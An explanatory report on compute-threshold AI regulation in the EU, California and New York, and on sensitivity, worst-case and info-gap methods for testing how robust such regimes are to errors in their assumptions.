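# Robustness of AI governance regimes to small changes in their key assumptions

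## What a compute-reporting regime assumes

A compute-reporting regime imposes legal duties on companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models, according to how much computation the training used. Only a company that trains a model with more than a stated amount must notify an authority, publish safety documents or report serious incidents. The European Union, California and New York have enacted such rules, and the US federal government had them from October 2023 to January 2025.

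Computation suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But rules that rely on it work only if certain quantities, such as the amount of computation a dangerous model needs, are close to what the drafters assumed, and the drafters had little evidence for most of these assumptions.

### Counting computation

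A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers using a body of data, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total amount of that arithmetic. Its usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is a different unit, which measures how many of these operations a chip can perform each second.

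*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. By the same arithmetic, ten thousand of these chips would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a little over five weeks, and the 10^26 that American lawmakers prefer in about a year. Real training runs would take longer because they fall short of top speed.

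People compare totals this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The European and American thresholds are one order of magnitude apart, while a doubling is 0.3 of an order. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, or 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, the largest training runs go from the lower threshold to the higher one in roughly 20 months.

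A developer can also estimate the total from the design of the model. For language models the common formula is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The six has a simple origin. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameter costs about twice as much again. A hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. It falls under the European rule and outside the American ones. The formula is rough, and for designs that use only some of their parameters on each token, N has to be the number in use.

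Running a finished model, called inference, needs only the prediction part, about 2 × N operations per token. A 1,000-token answer from the same hypothetical model takes 8 × 10^14 FLOP, a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. But a popular service gives many answers, and once the model has processed more than three times as many tokens as it was trained on, running it has taken more compute than training it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, notes that for widely used systems the gap can grow to several orders of magnitude. The thresholds count only the compute that goes into making the model. There is no agreed method for counting even that, so two honest developers may report different totals for the same run.

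### Six steps, six assumptions

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is a good example of how the steps of such a regime fit together, because the statute is short and each step has its own clause. The table lists each step with the assumption it depends on. It follows the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws.

| Step | What SB 53 provides | What has to be true for the step to work |
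|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The developer adds up the operations in the original training run and in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Developers can forecast the total, and different developers would arrive at nearly the same figure |
| Comparison with a threshold | Above 10^26 operations, the model is a "frontier model" | Dangerous models need more than this amount, and most harmless ones need less |
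| Duty | A transparency report with each new model; incident reports within 15 days; for developers with revenue above $500 million, also a published safety framework and regular summaries of risks from internal use | The duties reduce the danger, take effect early enough, and produce no more paper than the authority can read |
| Checking | Public documents, incident reports from members of the public, protection for whistleblowers | Somebody would notice a missing report or an uncounted training run |
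| Sanction | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | A developer expects to lose more from a violation than it gains |
| Revision | Yearly advice from the state's Department of Technology on the definitions, the first due by January 1, 2027 | The threshold changes before technology has overtaken it, and in the right direction |

A failure at any one step can undo the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the first three assumptions holds for nine dangerous models in ten, independently of the others. Then the duties work for about 73 percent of dangerous models (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), even if every developer is willing to comply. For unwilling developers, the checks and sanctions must also hold, and if each does so at the same rate, the figure falls to 59 percent. Real failures would not be independent, so the numbers only illustrate how modest weaknesses compound.

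Verification is the least developed step in California's SB 53. The transparency report must include the model's release date, languages, intended uses and several other items, but not its training compute, and no other clause requires a developer to disclose that total. Each developer does the calculation itself and decides whether it meets the threshold. Strictly speaking, SB 53 uses compute to trigger reports about other things. The drafters seem to have recognized the difficulty of verification, since the law requires the Department of Technology, when advising on new definitions, to consider whether outsiders could verify who falls under them. Heim and Koessler think such verification is feasible in principle, for instance through companies that rent out computing capacity.

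Revising the threshold also assumes that regulators know which way to move it. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler also list reasons to raise it: regulators may learn that the models in scope pose little risk, or cheaper computing may subject more and more small companies to requirements meant for large ones.

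### The rules in December 2026

The EU has the lowest threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. Duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2, 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Providers of models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, as Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* explains. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since July 2026, mainly postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems such as recruitment software and did not change this timetable. Enforcement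 is at an early stage. In October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies to questions about their safety measures, and Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that such questions do not by themselves establish a violation.

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows it closely after amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026. The bill text published by the New York State Senate has the same 10^26 threshold, $500 million revenue line and rule for counting later modifications. The New York act shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations and requires large developers to file a disclosure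 statement. The statement covers ownership and contacts, not compute, although the supervising office may demand further information.

The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. To prepare, the state opened a registration portal on November 10, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later, the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, that takes effect at the same time. It adds independent audits of compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, and so gives the checking step more weight than the other two laws do.

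The two federal instruments that used a compute threshold are gone. Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023, required developers to tell the government about ongoing or planned training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on taking office. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule that the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, applied the same threshold to exports of unpublished model weights (a model's trained parameters). In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

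Congress has not replaced them. As of December 2, 2026, states were still acting without comprehensive federal legislation, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The closest candidate for a replacement is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would cover developers of models above 10^26 operations. Its first version would have barred new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), an outline that one of the bill's sponsors released on November 19 would let stricter state laws remain in force.

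The 10^26 threshold appears in the revoked order, the abandoned export rule, the Californian and New York statutes and the pending federal bill. A failed Utah bill had it too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). This uniformity helps companies, which need only one calculation, but it makes the laws less robust as a group, because they would all miss the same models if the threshold were wrong. SB 53 also directs the Department of Technology to align its recommended definitions with federal ones where these suit the law's purposes, which would carry a federal mistake into California.

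### When a regime still works

A regime's outcome depends on quantities called parameters, such as the compute a dangerous model needs, the rate at which that amount falls, and the chance that an authority discovers a violation. Drafters work with a best estimate of each. A regime that meets a stated standard at those estimates may be well designed, but it is robust only if it also meets the standard at the other values the parameters might plausibly take.

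An example with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose that drafters expect expert-level help with biological weapons to appear first in models trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and set the threshold at 10^26. This leaves a margin of about half an order of magnitude between the two figures. If the ability appears at 1.5 × 10^26, the drafters were wrong by a factor of two, but the law still covers the model. If it appears at 8 × 10^25, they were wrong by a factor of almost four, and the first dangerous model does not have to be reported. A fourfold error is plausible. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

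Legislators can correct a threshold set at the wrong level by changing the number in the statute. But if training compute no longer determines how dangerous a model is, changing the threshold will not fix the regime. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) describes developments that could have this effect. Models become more capable when they spend more computation on each answer, when developers embed them in software that lets them use tools and keep a memory, and when engineers compress them to run on ordinary hardware. None of the threshold rules that the paper surveys attaches a duty to inference. The California legislature acknowledged a related point in the opening findings of SB 53, that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and may then need further legislation.

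The line between the two sorts of error is not always sharp. Algorithmic progress changes how AI models are built, but as long as it is gradual, one number describes it well enough, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. That number would not capture a sudden switch to another way of building AI models. This limits what any robustness test can show, because varying the parameters in a model of the regime tests only the errors that the model can represent.

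The definition also leaves open what "works" means, and someone has to settle that before testing can begin. Other industries have set numerical standards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, but it sets no acceptable probability for one. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to decide such matters alone, and would use compute only as a first filter.

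Without an official figure, an analyst has to choose a standard and state which one. One possible standard is the share of dangerous models that the threshold covers. Another is whether the workload is manageable, both for the authority that reads the reports and for small companies that have to meet the requirements. The legislature's stated aim of tracking the frontier without burdening companies behind it combines these two standards but includes no figure for either. A third standard is deterrence, meaning that violations are unprofitable.

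A regime can be robust to errors in one of these assumptions and fragile to errors in another. Lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP means that the estimate of how much compute makes a model dangerous can be too high by a further factor of ten before a dangerous model goes unreported. But the lower threshold also covers many more models, and the office's workload then depends on how fast their number grows. Suppose ten models a year exceed the lower threshold at first and the office can handle forty a year. The office can keep up for two years if the number doubles every year, but for only about fifteen months if it triples. Deterrence hardly changes in either case, since it depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of discovery.

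## Sensitivity analysis: which assumptions move the outcome

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's result depends on its inputs. The analyst changes the assumptions in a formula or simulation and records how far the outcome moves, to learn which assumptions need better evidence and which hardly matter. Uncertainty analysis estimates how far off the overall result could be. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) note in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* that many modellers confuse the two. Ideally the uncertainty analysis comes first, because a sensitivity analysis divides the total uncertainty among its sources.

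In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst lists the assumptions, writes the outcome as a function of them, chooses a plausible range for each, varies them within those ranges, and ranks them by their effect on the outcome. The choice of ranges often determines the ranking.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A legislature sets a threshold of T = 10^26 FLOP. A feared capability needs C = 10^27 FLOP today, and better algorithms divide that requirement by g = 3 every year. Developers may miscount, so a model's true compute is u times the figure they report. The best estimate is u = 1, which means the reports are accurate.

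A model trained with X FLOP appears in the reports as X/u, so the rule covers it only if X is at least uT. After t years the capability needs C/g^t. The threshold stops working when this requirement has fallen to uT, and solving C/g^t = uT for t gives

t = log10(C/(uT)) / log10(g).

The numerator is the margin in orders of magnitude, corrected for miscounting, and the denominator is the number of orders of magnitude that progress removes each year. With the best estimates, t = 1/0.477 = 2.10 years. After that, a developer could build a model with the feared capability without having to report it.

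An elasticity is the percentage by which the outcome changes when one input rises by one percent and the others stay the same. For an input x,

E_x = (∂t/∂x) × (x/t).

The formula for t gives the same answer with natural logarithms, which are easier to differentiate:

E_C = 1/ln(C/(uT)) = 1/ln 10 ≈ 0.43

E_u = −1/ln(C/(uT)) ≈ −0.43

E_g = −1/ln(g) = −1/ln 3 ≈ −0.91

T has the same elasticity as u, but legislators choose T, so it is not uncertain in the same sense. A given percentage error in the efficiency rate g moves the expiry date about twice as much as the same error in u or C. If g is ten percent higher than assumed, the threshold expires two months early, while a ten percent higher C makes it last one month longer.

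Elasticities are accurate only near the best estimate. If g is 2, a third lower than assumed, extrapolating from the elasticity implies that the threshold will last 2.73 years, while the formula gives 3.32. Elasticities also depend on the margin. If the capability needed only 3 × 10^26 FLOP today, the elasticity for C would be 0.91, and it grows without limit as the margin shrinks. Finally, they depend on how progress is measured. Expressing the same rate of progress as 0.477 orders of magnitude a year, instead of a yearly factor of 3, changes the elasticity to exactly −1.

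A more serious problem is that an elasticity doesn't measure how wrong the estimate of an input might be. An input with a large elasticity adds no uncertainty to the outcome if its value is known. A better measure of importance is the elasticity multiplied by the width of the input's plausible range, which on this scale is ln(highest value/lowest value). The table shows this product for three invented ranges.

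| Assumption | Range | Elasticity (without sign) | Elasticity × width | Years the threshold works, at the low and high ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, compute the capability needs today | 3.2 × 10^26 to 3.2 × 10^27 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.05 and 3.14 |
| g, efficiency rate | 2 to 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 3.32 and 1.53 |
| u, true compute over reported compute | 0.5 to 2 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 2.73 and 1.46 |

C now comes first, despite its lower elasticity, because its range covers a factor of ten and the range of g covers only a factor of 2.25. If new research narrowed C to within a factor of two either way, its score would drop to 0.60 and g would lead. Real rankings can change just as easily, so anyone who presents one should include the ranges.

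### What one-at-a-time tests leave out

The last column of the table shows a one-at-a-time test, in which the analyst moves one input to each end of its range and keeps the others at their best estimates. In this test, the threshold lasts between 1.05 and 3.32 years. But several estimates could be wrong at once. The formula gives 0.30 years if all three err in the harmful direction and 5.98 years if all three err in the other, so the one-at-a-time test covers less than half of the full range.

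Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, explain this objection geometrically. They treat each input as one dimension of a cube with sides of length one and the best estimates at its centre. Changing a single input moves at most half a unit from the centre, which reaches the middle of a face but never a corner, so all the points that a one-at-a-time test can reach lie within a sphere that just touches the faces. This sphere fills about half of the cube when there are three inputs, but only 0.25 percent of the equivalent shape when there are ten, and the test leaves the rest unexamined. The test also misses most of the sphere, as Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues point out, because it only follows a few straight lines through the centre.

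A one-at-a-time test examines few of the possible combinations of inputs, but its answer can still be right. If the effects of the inputs simply add up, testing a few values of each is enough to work out the result for every combination. The test goes wrong when inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another, as often happens in governance regimes. Doubling a fine achieves nothing if the authority never discovers a violation, and better detection achieves little if the fine is trivial. An analyst who starts from a low fine and a low detection probability, and raises them separately, may wrongly conclude that neither matters.

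One-at-a-time tests are still common. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles on real options, a method of valuing an investor's freedom to wait or change course, and found that the field relies heavily on such tests. Saltelli and colleagues found the same fault in many highly cited papers across disciplines. They attribute it partly to convenience, because when only one input changes, any change in the result must come from that input. They also suspect that modellers avoid full tests because these may produce a wide range of results, which whoever commissioned the model may not want to see.

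### Varying everything at once

A global test varies all the inputs together. The usual version draws thousands of random combinations from the ranges, computes the outcome for each, and divides the variance of the outcome (its average squared distance from the mean) among the inputs. The resulting shares, two for each input, are called Sobol' indices. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) describes them as the recommended practice in the field.

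The first-order index is

S_i = V[E(t | x_i)] / V(t).

To compute it, the analyst fixes the input x_i at some value, averages t over all the other inputs, and measures the variance of this average as x_i moves through its range. Dividing that by the total variance of t gives the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of x_i.

The total index is

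S_Ti = E[V(t | x_~i)] / V(t),

where x_~i stands for all the inputs except x_i. Here the analyst fixes everything else, measures the variance that x_i still causes, and averages the result over the possible values of the others. The total index includes interactions, so it is never smaller than the first-order index, and the gap between them shows how much x_i acts through its combinations with other inputs. By the convention in *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022), the first-order index guides the choice of what to research, and an input counts as unimportant only if its total index is close to zero.

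The worked example is simple enough that we can calculate both indices exactly. Suppose the three inputs are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale. The threshold then lasts 2.20 years on average, with a standard deviation of 0.91 years.

Legislators may care more about whether the threshold lasts long enough than about the spread. For yes-or-no questions, Kozlova and Yeomans recommend Monte Carlo filtering, which sorts the combinations into successes and failures and compares the inputs in the two groups. Here, a combination succeeds if the threshold works for at least a year, the interval at which California's Department of Technology advises on its definitions. About 7 percent of the combinations fail. The last column below shows the share of those failures in which each input was on the harmful side of its best estimate.

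| Assumption | First-order index | Total index | On the harmful side, share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, compute the capability needs today | 0.49 | 0.51 | 100% |
| g, efficiency rate | 0.30 | 0.33 | 78% |
| u, true compute over reported compute | 0.18 | 0.19 | 96% |

Interactions account for only about 3 percent of the variance, so here the one-at-a-time test ranked the assumptions correctly and got only the spread wrong. Miscounting contributes least to the variance, yet the last column shows that it plays a part in nearly every failure, more often than fast algorithmic progress does. This is because even the lowest C in the range leaves a margin of half an order of magnitude, which lasts a year unless g exceeds 3.2. Underreporting is usually also needed to use up that margin within a year. Which assumption matters most therefore depends on the standard the regime has to meet.

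These results also depend on the inputs being independent, which is doubtful here. Evidence that algorithms are improving faster than expected would raise the estimate of g and probably lower the estimate of C, since some of the improvement would already have happened. The harmful errors would then tend to occur together, and the failure rate would exceed 7 percent.

### How AI governance models test themselves

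Few models of AI governance come with any sensitivity analysis. Two from 2026 do, and both report that their conclusions are robust.

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 firms over 300 days. A language model decided whether each firm would adopt AI tools and whether it would insure against the losses they might cause. Across three runs with different random seeds, which fix the simulation's chance events, 84.4 percent of firms were using AI at the end when insurance was available and 75.0 percent when it was not. An average of 1.33 firms went bankrupt with insurance available, compared with 4.33 without it.

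Using one of the three seeds, Yuan and colleagues changed seven mechanisms one at a time, each to a low and then a high setting. The mechanisms included the productivity of AI, the severity of losses, the price of insurance and the number of neighbours each firm observes. In all fourteen comparisons, insurance increased adoption by between 3.9 and 12.6 percentage points and left the simulated economy with more capital. It reduced bankruptcies in thirteen comparisons and did not change them in the one with expensive insurance.

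This is decent evidence that the direction of the effect does not depend on the exact setting of any one of these mechanisms, but much weaker evidence about which of them matters. In the main experiment, the gain in adoption was 5.9, 13.4 and 8.9 points for the three seeds, so chance alone moved the result almost as much as the fourteen changes did. If the paper lists the seeds in the same order throughout, the unmodified run for the tested seed gave 5.9 points, and thirteen of the fourteen changes increased the gain. Both sparser and denser networks doubled it, which looks more like noise than an effect of the network. Repeating each comparison with many seeds would separate the two.

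The tests also varied productivity, loss severity and price by only about ten percent each way, a narrow range for a type of insurance with little claims history. Other settings stayed fixed, including the rule that magnifies the worst losses, even though the insurance is mainly meant to protect against those losses. No test changed several assumptions at once, for example by pairing expensive insurance with weak coverage. Tests that change one assumption at a time stay inside Saltelli and Annoni's sphere, which in seven dimensions fills less than 4 percent of the space.

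The amount of computation needed is a fair excuse for some of this. The six main runs took about 260,000 model-backed decisions and negotiation rounds. Testing every combination of low and high settings would need 128 comparisons of two runs each, or roughly 11 million decisions and rounds at the same average per run. But a random sample of a few dozen combinations would have been feasible and more informative than fourteen separate changes.

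A different weakness affects Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. Sahoo models how institutions that hand decisions over to AI systems lose the ability to challenge them. If K is that human capacity, then each year

K_(t+1) = K_t × (1 − δ × D_t − α × [1 if capacity goes unused, otherwise 0]).

D is the share of decisions that humans no longer deliberate on, δ the rate at which delegation erodes capacity, and α the rate at which it withers from disuse. Below a certain level of K, recovery becomes infeasible. Sahoo tested three scenarios:

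| Scenario | δ | α | Years until recovery is infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.03 | 0.02 | 40 to 50 |
| Baseline | 0.08 | 0.09 | 15 to 20 |
| Fast | 0.15 | 0.15 | 8 to 12 |

In all three, capacity eventually crosses the point of no return. Standard remedies, such as registers for contesting decisions, delay this by five to ten years but don't prevent it. Sahoo argues that policymakers should be confident in far-reaching institutional reform because the endpoint stays the same, even though its date is very uncertain.

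The scenarios show that the date depends heavily on the two rates, but they cannot show which rate is responsible, because both change together. Kozlova and Yeomans list this as a standard drawback of scenario analysis, and *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012), on auditing models used for policy, recommends treating the scenario as one more variable in a single analysis. The date also matters, because a delay of five to ten years is modest if the danger is half a century away but nearly doubles the time available if the danger is ten years away.

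The equation guarantees the endpoint. Both rates are positive, so the expression in brackets can never exceed one, and capacity can only fall or stay level. As long as institutions keep delegating a substantial share of decisions, every choice of δ and α leads to the same endpoint. Sahoo also reports that a full package of reforms leads to a recovery. The published equation cannot produce one, so the reforms must enter through some additional term, and the case for them depends on that term.

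A more demanding test would let institutions rebuild some capacity each year, for example by hiring and training, and would vary the rate. Even with complete delegation and disuse, rebuilding at 5 percent a year would halt the decline in Sahoo's slow scenario, and 17 percent would halt it in the baseline. The three scenarios don't address the empirical question of whether institutions can rebuild that fast.

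*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025), a review of models that combine economics with climate science, separates uncertainty about a model's parameters from uncertainty about its structure, meaning what it includes and how the parts connect. The weight given to future generations is a parameter, and the estimated damage from each additional unit of carbon emissions varies considerably with it. Tipping points, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, are part of the structure. Cai reports that including five interacting tipping risks raised the initial estimate of this damage nearly eightfold. Varying the parameters of a model without tipping points would not have revealed this increase.

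### Assumptions without numbers

Some assumptions are left out of formulas because nobody has noticed them. Going through a regime step by step, as in the earlier table on SB 53, can reveal them. So can red-teaming, in which people look for ways to make a plan fail.

*A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal by the campaign group ControlAI, would ban the most powerful AI systems for 20 years and rely on politically independent national regulators to license large models. A red-teaming exercise on how the treaty would fare in China identified four doubtful assumptions: that regulators would be independent, that local governments would enforce national rules, that laboratories would police themselves, and that the government would still want the treaty once it no longer depended on foreign chips. Some of these doubts have precedents. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017,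 local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries, until the central government sent its own inspectors. The exercise recommended designing the treaty to work without independent regulators. China's nuclear regulators, for example, belong to Party-led ministries, but they have technical competence and the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out inspections alongside them.

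Red-teaming can extend the ranges in a sensitivity analysis or add new inputs, but it provides no probabilities, and its findings depend on who takes part. A specialist in chip smuggling would probably have produced a different list. In one scenario from the exercise, a laboratory trains several models, each below the threshold, and merges them into a much more capable one. In the worked example, an authority that counted ten equal parts separately would see only a tenth of the true compute. That makes u equal to 10 and t equal to zero, so the threshold would fail on the day it took effect. This case falls outside the range of 0.5 to 2, which seemed generous for honest counting errors.

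## Worst-case analysis: how much error a regime survives

The worst case over a set of parameter values is the combination with the worst outcome. A regime that meets its standard in the worst case also meets it everywhere else in the set, so an analyst who trusts the set doesn't need probabilities. The worst case is easy to find in the worked example from the last section. It combines the highest g and u with the lowest C, and gave 0.30 years. In models where an input helps at some levels and harms at others, the worst case can lie anywhere in the set, so a computer has to search for it.

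The result depends heavily on the size of the set, and a large enough set makes almost any regime fail. An analyst can avoid choosing a size by fixing the standard first and then finding the robustness radius, which is the largest error at which the regime still meets that standard.

### Joint errors in the worked example

Suppose the legislature revises the threshold every two years, so each threshold has to work for at least that long. Under the best estimates, it works for two years and 35 days. The table shows what happens if the estimates are wrong by 5 percent in the harmful direction.

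| Harmful error of 5 percent in | Years the threshold works | Lasts until the review? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.10 | Yes |
| g, efficiency rate | 2.01 | Yes |
| C, compute the capability needs today | 2.05 | Yes |
| u, true compute over reported compute | 2.05 | Yes |
| All three | 1.92 | No |

The threshold passes all three single tests but fails the joint one. The error in g takes away 33 days and the other two errors take away 16 days each, for a total of 65 days, when there were only 35 to spare. Interaction between the inputs contributes almost nothing to the failure. An analyst who recorded these losses, and not just the three passes, could have added them up and predicted the failure. The problem gets worse with more assumptions. A regime with ten assumptions could pass ten single tests that each use up a fifth of the spare time, and still fail if all ten errors occurred together.

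To find the radius, let h be the size of the error. The true C is lower than the estimate by a factor of 1 + h, and the true g and u are higher by the same factor. After R years the threshold still works if

C/(u × T × g^R) ≥ (1 + h)^(R + 2),

where C, u and g are the best estimates. The left side compares the compute that the drafters expect the capability to need at the review with the smallest amount that the rule catches. In the example this ratio is 10^27/(10^26 × 3^2), or 10/9. With R = 2, the largest tolerable error satisfies (1 + h)^4 = 10/9, so h is about 0.027. The regime survives errors of up to 2.7 percent in all three estimates at once.

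The exponent is four because errors in C and u count once each and an error in g, which compounds over two years, counts twice. If only one estimate were wrong, the true value could exceed it by 5.4 percent for g or 11 percent for u.

A radius of this kind is the central idea of info-gap decision theory, which Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Haifa, developed from his work on the reliability of mechanical structures. The theory's basic question, according to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, is how far data and models can err while a design still gives an adequate result. Researchers have applied it in fields as different as safety engineering, conservation and medicine. In the notation of this example, the definition given by Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, is

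ĥ = max {h ≥ 0 : the regime meets its standard for every p in U(h)}.

Here p stands for the whole list of parameters, and U(h) for all the values they can take when no error exceeds h. The set U(0) contains only the best estimate, and as h increases, each new set contains all the earlier ones. The analyst doesn't know the true values or how far they lie from the estimates, and so solves for h instead of assuming a value for it.

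Ben-Haim's introductory example is a beam supported at both ends. The engineer estimates the load per metre as φ, but the true load may differ by up to h at any point. The beam fails if the bending moment, the turning force inside it, exceeds a critical value M. For a beam of length L, the largest possible moment is (φ + h) × L²/8, at the middle, so the beam survives any error up to a radius of 8M/L² − φ. With invented figures, a four-metre beam that can withstand 3,000 newton-metres and carries an estimated 1,000 newtons per metre has a radius of 500 newtons per metre. A shorter or stronger beam has a larger radius.

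A more demanding standard shrinks the radius or leaves it unchanged. In the worked example, the radius is 49 percent if the threshold only has to last a year, 21 percent for eighteen months and 2.7 percent for two years. It is zero for 2.10 years, the predicted lifetime. A design has no robustness for the performance that the best estimates predict, a property Ben-Haim calls zeroing. When an official schedules the next review for the predicted expiry date, the threshold will expire before the review if the estimates are even slightly too optimistic.

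Errors can also be favourable, so Ben-Haim pairs robustness with "opportuneness", the smallest error that makes a much better outcome possible. For the threshold in the example to last three years, all three estimates would have to be wrong by 22 percent in the favourable direction.

### Choosing between thresholds

Legislators can also use the worst case to choose among options. The maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1945, selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It amounts to assuming that whichever option they choose will turn out as badly as it can.

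Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, shows how cautious the maximin rule is. Someone may open one of several envelopes and keep the money. One envelope holds either 201 or 202 Australian dollars. Another holds one of six amounts, ranging from 2 dollars to 500 million. A person following maximin picks the first envelope, because its smallest possible amount, 201 dollars, is more than the other's 2 dollars.

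Minimax regret is a less pessimistic rule. An option's regret is the difference between its outcome and the best outcome any option would have achieved in the same circumstances. The rule selects the option with the lowest maximum regret. The following table applies both rules to three thresholds. It gives invented yearly costs in millions of dollars, which combine the expense of compliance and the harm from dangerous models. Regret is in brackets.

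| Threshold | Capability needs 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Capability needs 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Capability needs 3 × 10^27 FLOP | Highest cost | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 150 (0) | 60 (40) | 50 (48) | 150 | 48 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 160 (10) | 20 (0) | 10 (8) | 160 | 10 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 190 (40) | 70 (50) | 2 (0) | 190 | 50 |

Maximin selects the stricter threshold, 10^25, and minimax regret selects 10^26. The stricter threshold saves $10 million if the capability arrives early and wastes $40 million otherwise, so it saves money on average only if the probability of early arrival is more than 80 percent. Maximin does not use that probability, and critics of worst-case methods object that this leads decision-makers to overpay for protection.

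This objection no longer holds when the worst case is much worse under the cheaper option. If an early capability cost $300 million under the 10^26 threshold, and more under the 10^27 one, minimax regret would select the 10^25 threshold as well. Many people who want AI regulation expect losses like these, small in most futures and enormous in a few. Whether caution is excessive therefore depends on the size of the losses, and estimates of that size are disputed.

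### Objections to the radius

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has criticized info-gap theory for years. One of his complaints is that Ben-Haim presents the theory as radically new when it is a form of maximin. The theory's defenders answer that maximin needs a worst case and info-gap has none. Slides from Technion (2017) list "No known worst case" among the features of an info-gap model, because h has no upper limit and a larger error is always conceivable.

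Sniedovich's proof avoids this problem. He lets the decision-maker choose both an option and an error size h, after which nature chooses the most harmful parameter values within that error. The decision-maker scores h if the option still meets the standard and zero if it does not. The robustness radius is the highest score the decision-maker can guarantee. This definition needs only a worst case for each h, which exists even if there is no worst case overall. The proof looks sound. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* adds that the radius is the same as the "radius of stability", which mathematicians and control engineers already used. Neither the proof nor this equivalence makes the radius wrong.

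His other, more serious objection is that the radius describes only the neighbourhood of the best estimate. If researchers discovered that the efficiency rate might be 10 a year, far above the 4.5 at the top of the earlier range, the radius in the example would remain 2.7 percent, because the calculation doesn't depend on values that far from the estimate. Sniedovich proves this in general. Under severe uncertainty the best estimate is likely to be badly wrong, so the true values may be far from the region the analyst examined.

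The radius can also change a great deal with the estimate. Sniedovich considers an investor who divides a sum between two securities and wants a unit of the portfolio to be worth at least 10. If the estimated future values are 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put three fifths of the money into the first. If both are 20, the most robust choice is an even split, and the radius is almost twice as large. An investor who doesn't know which pair of estimates is better therefore can't determine which portfolio is more robust.

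The same is true of the threshold example. If the best estimate of C were 9 × 10^26 instead of 10^27, the radius would be zero. If it were 3.2 × 10^27, the top of the range in the last section, the radius would be 37 percent. A drafter could therefore make the regime look robust just by choosing a high estimate of C.

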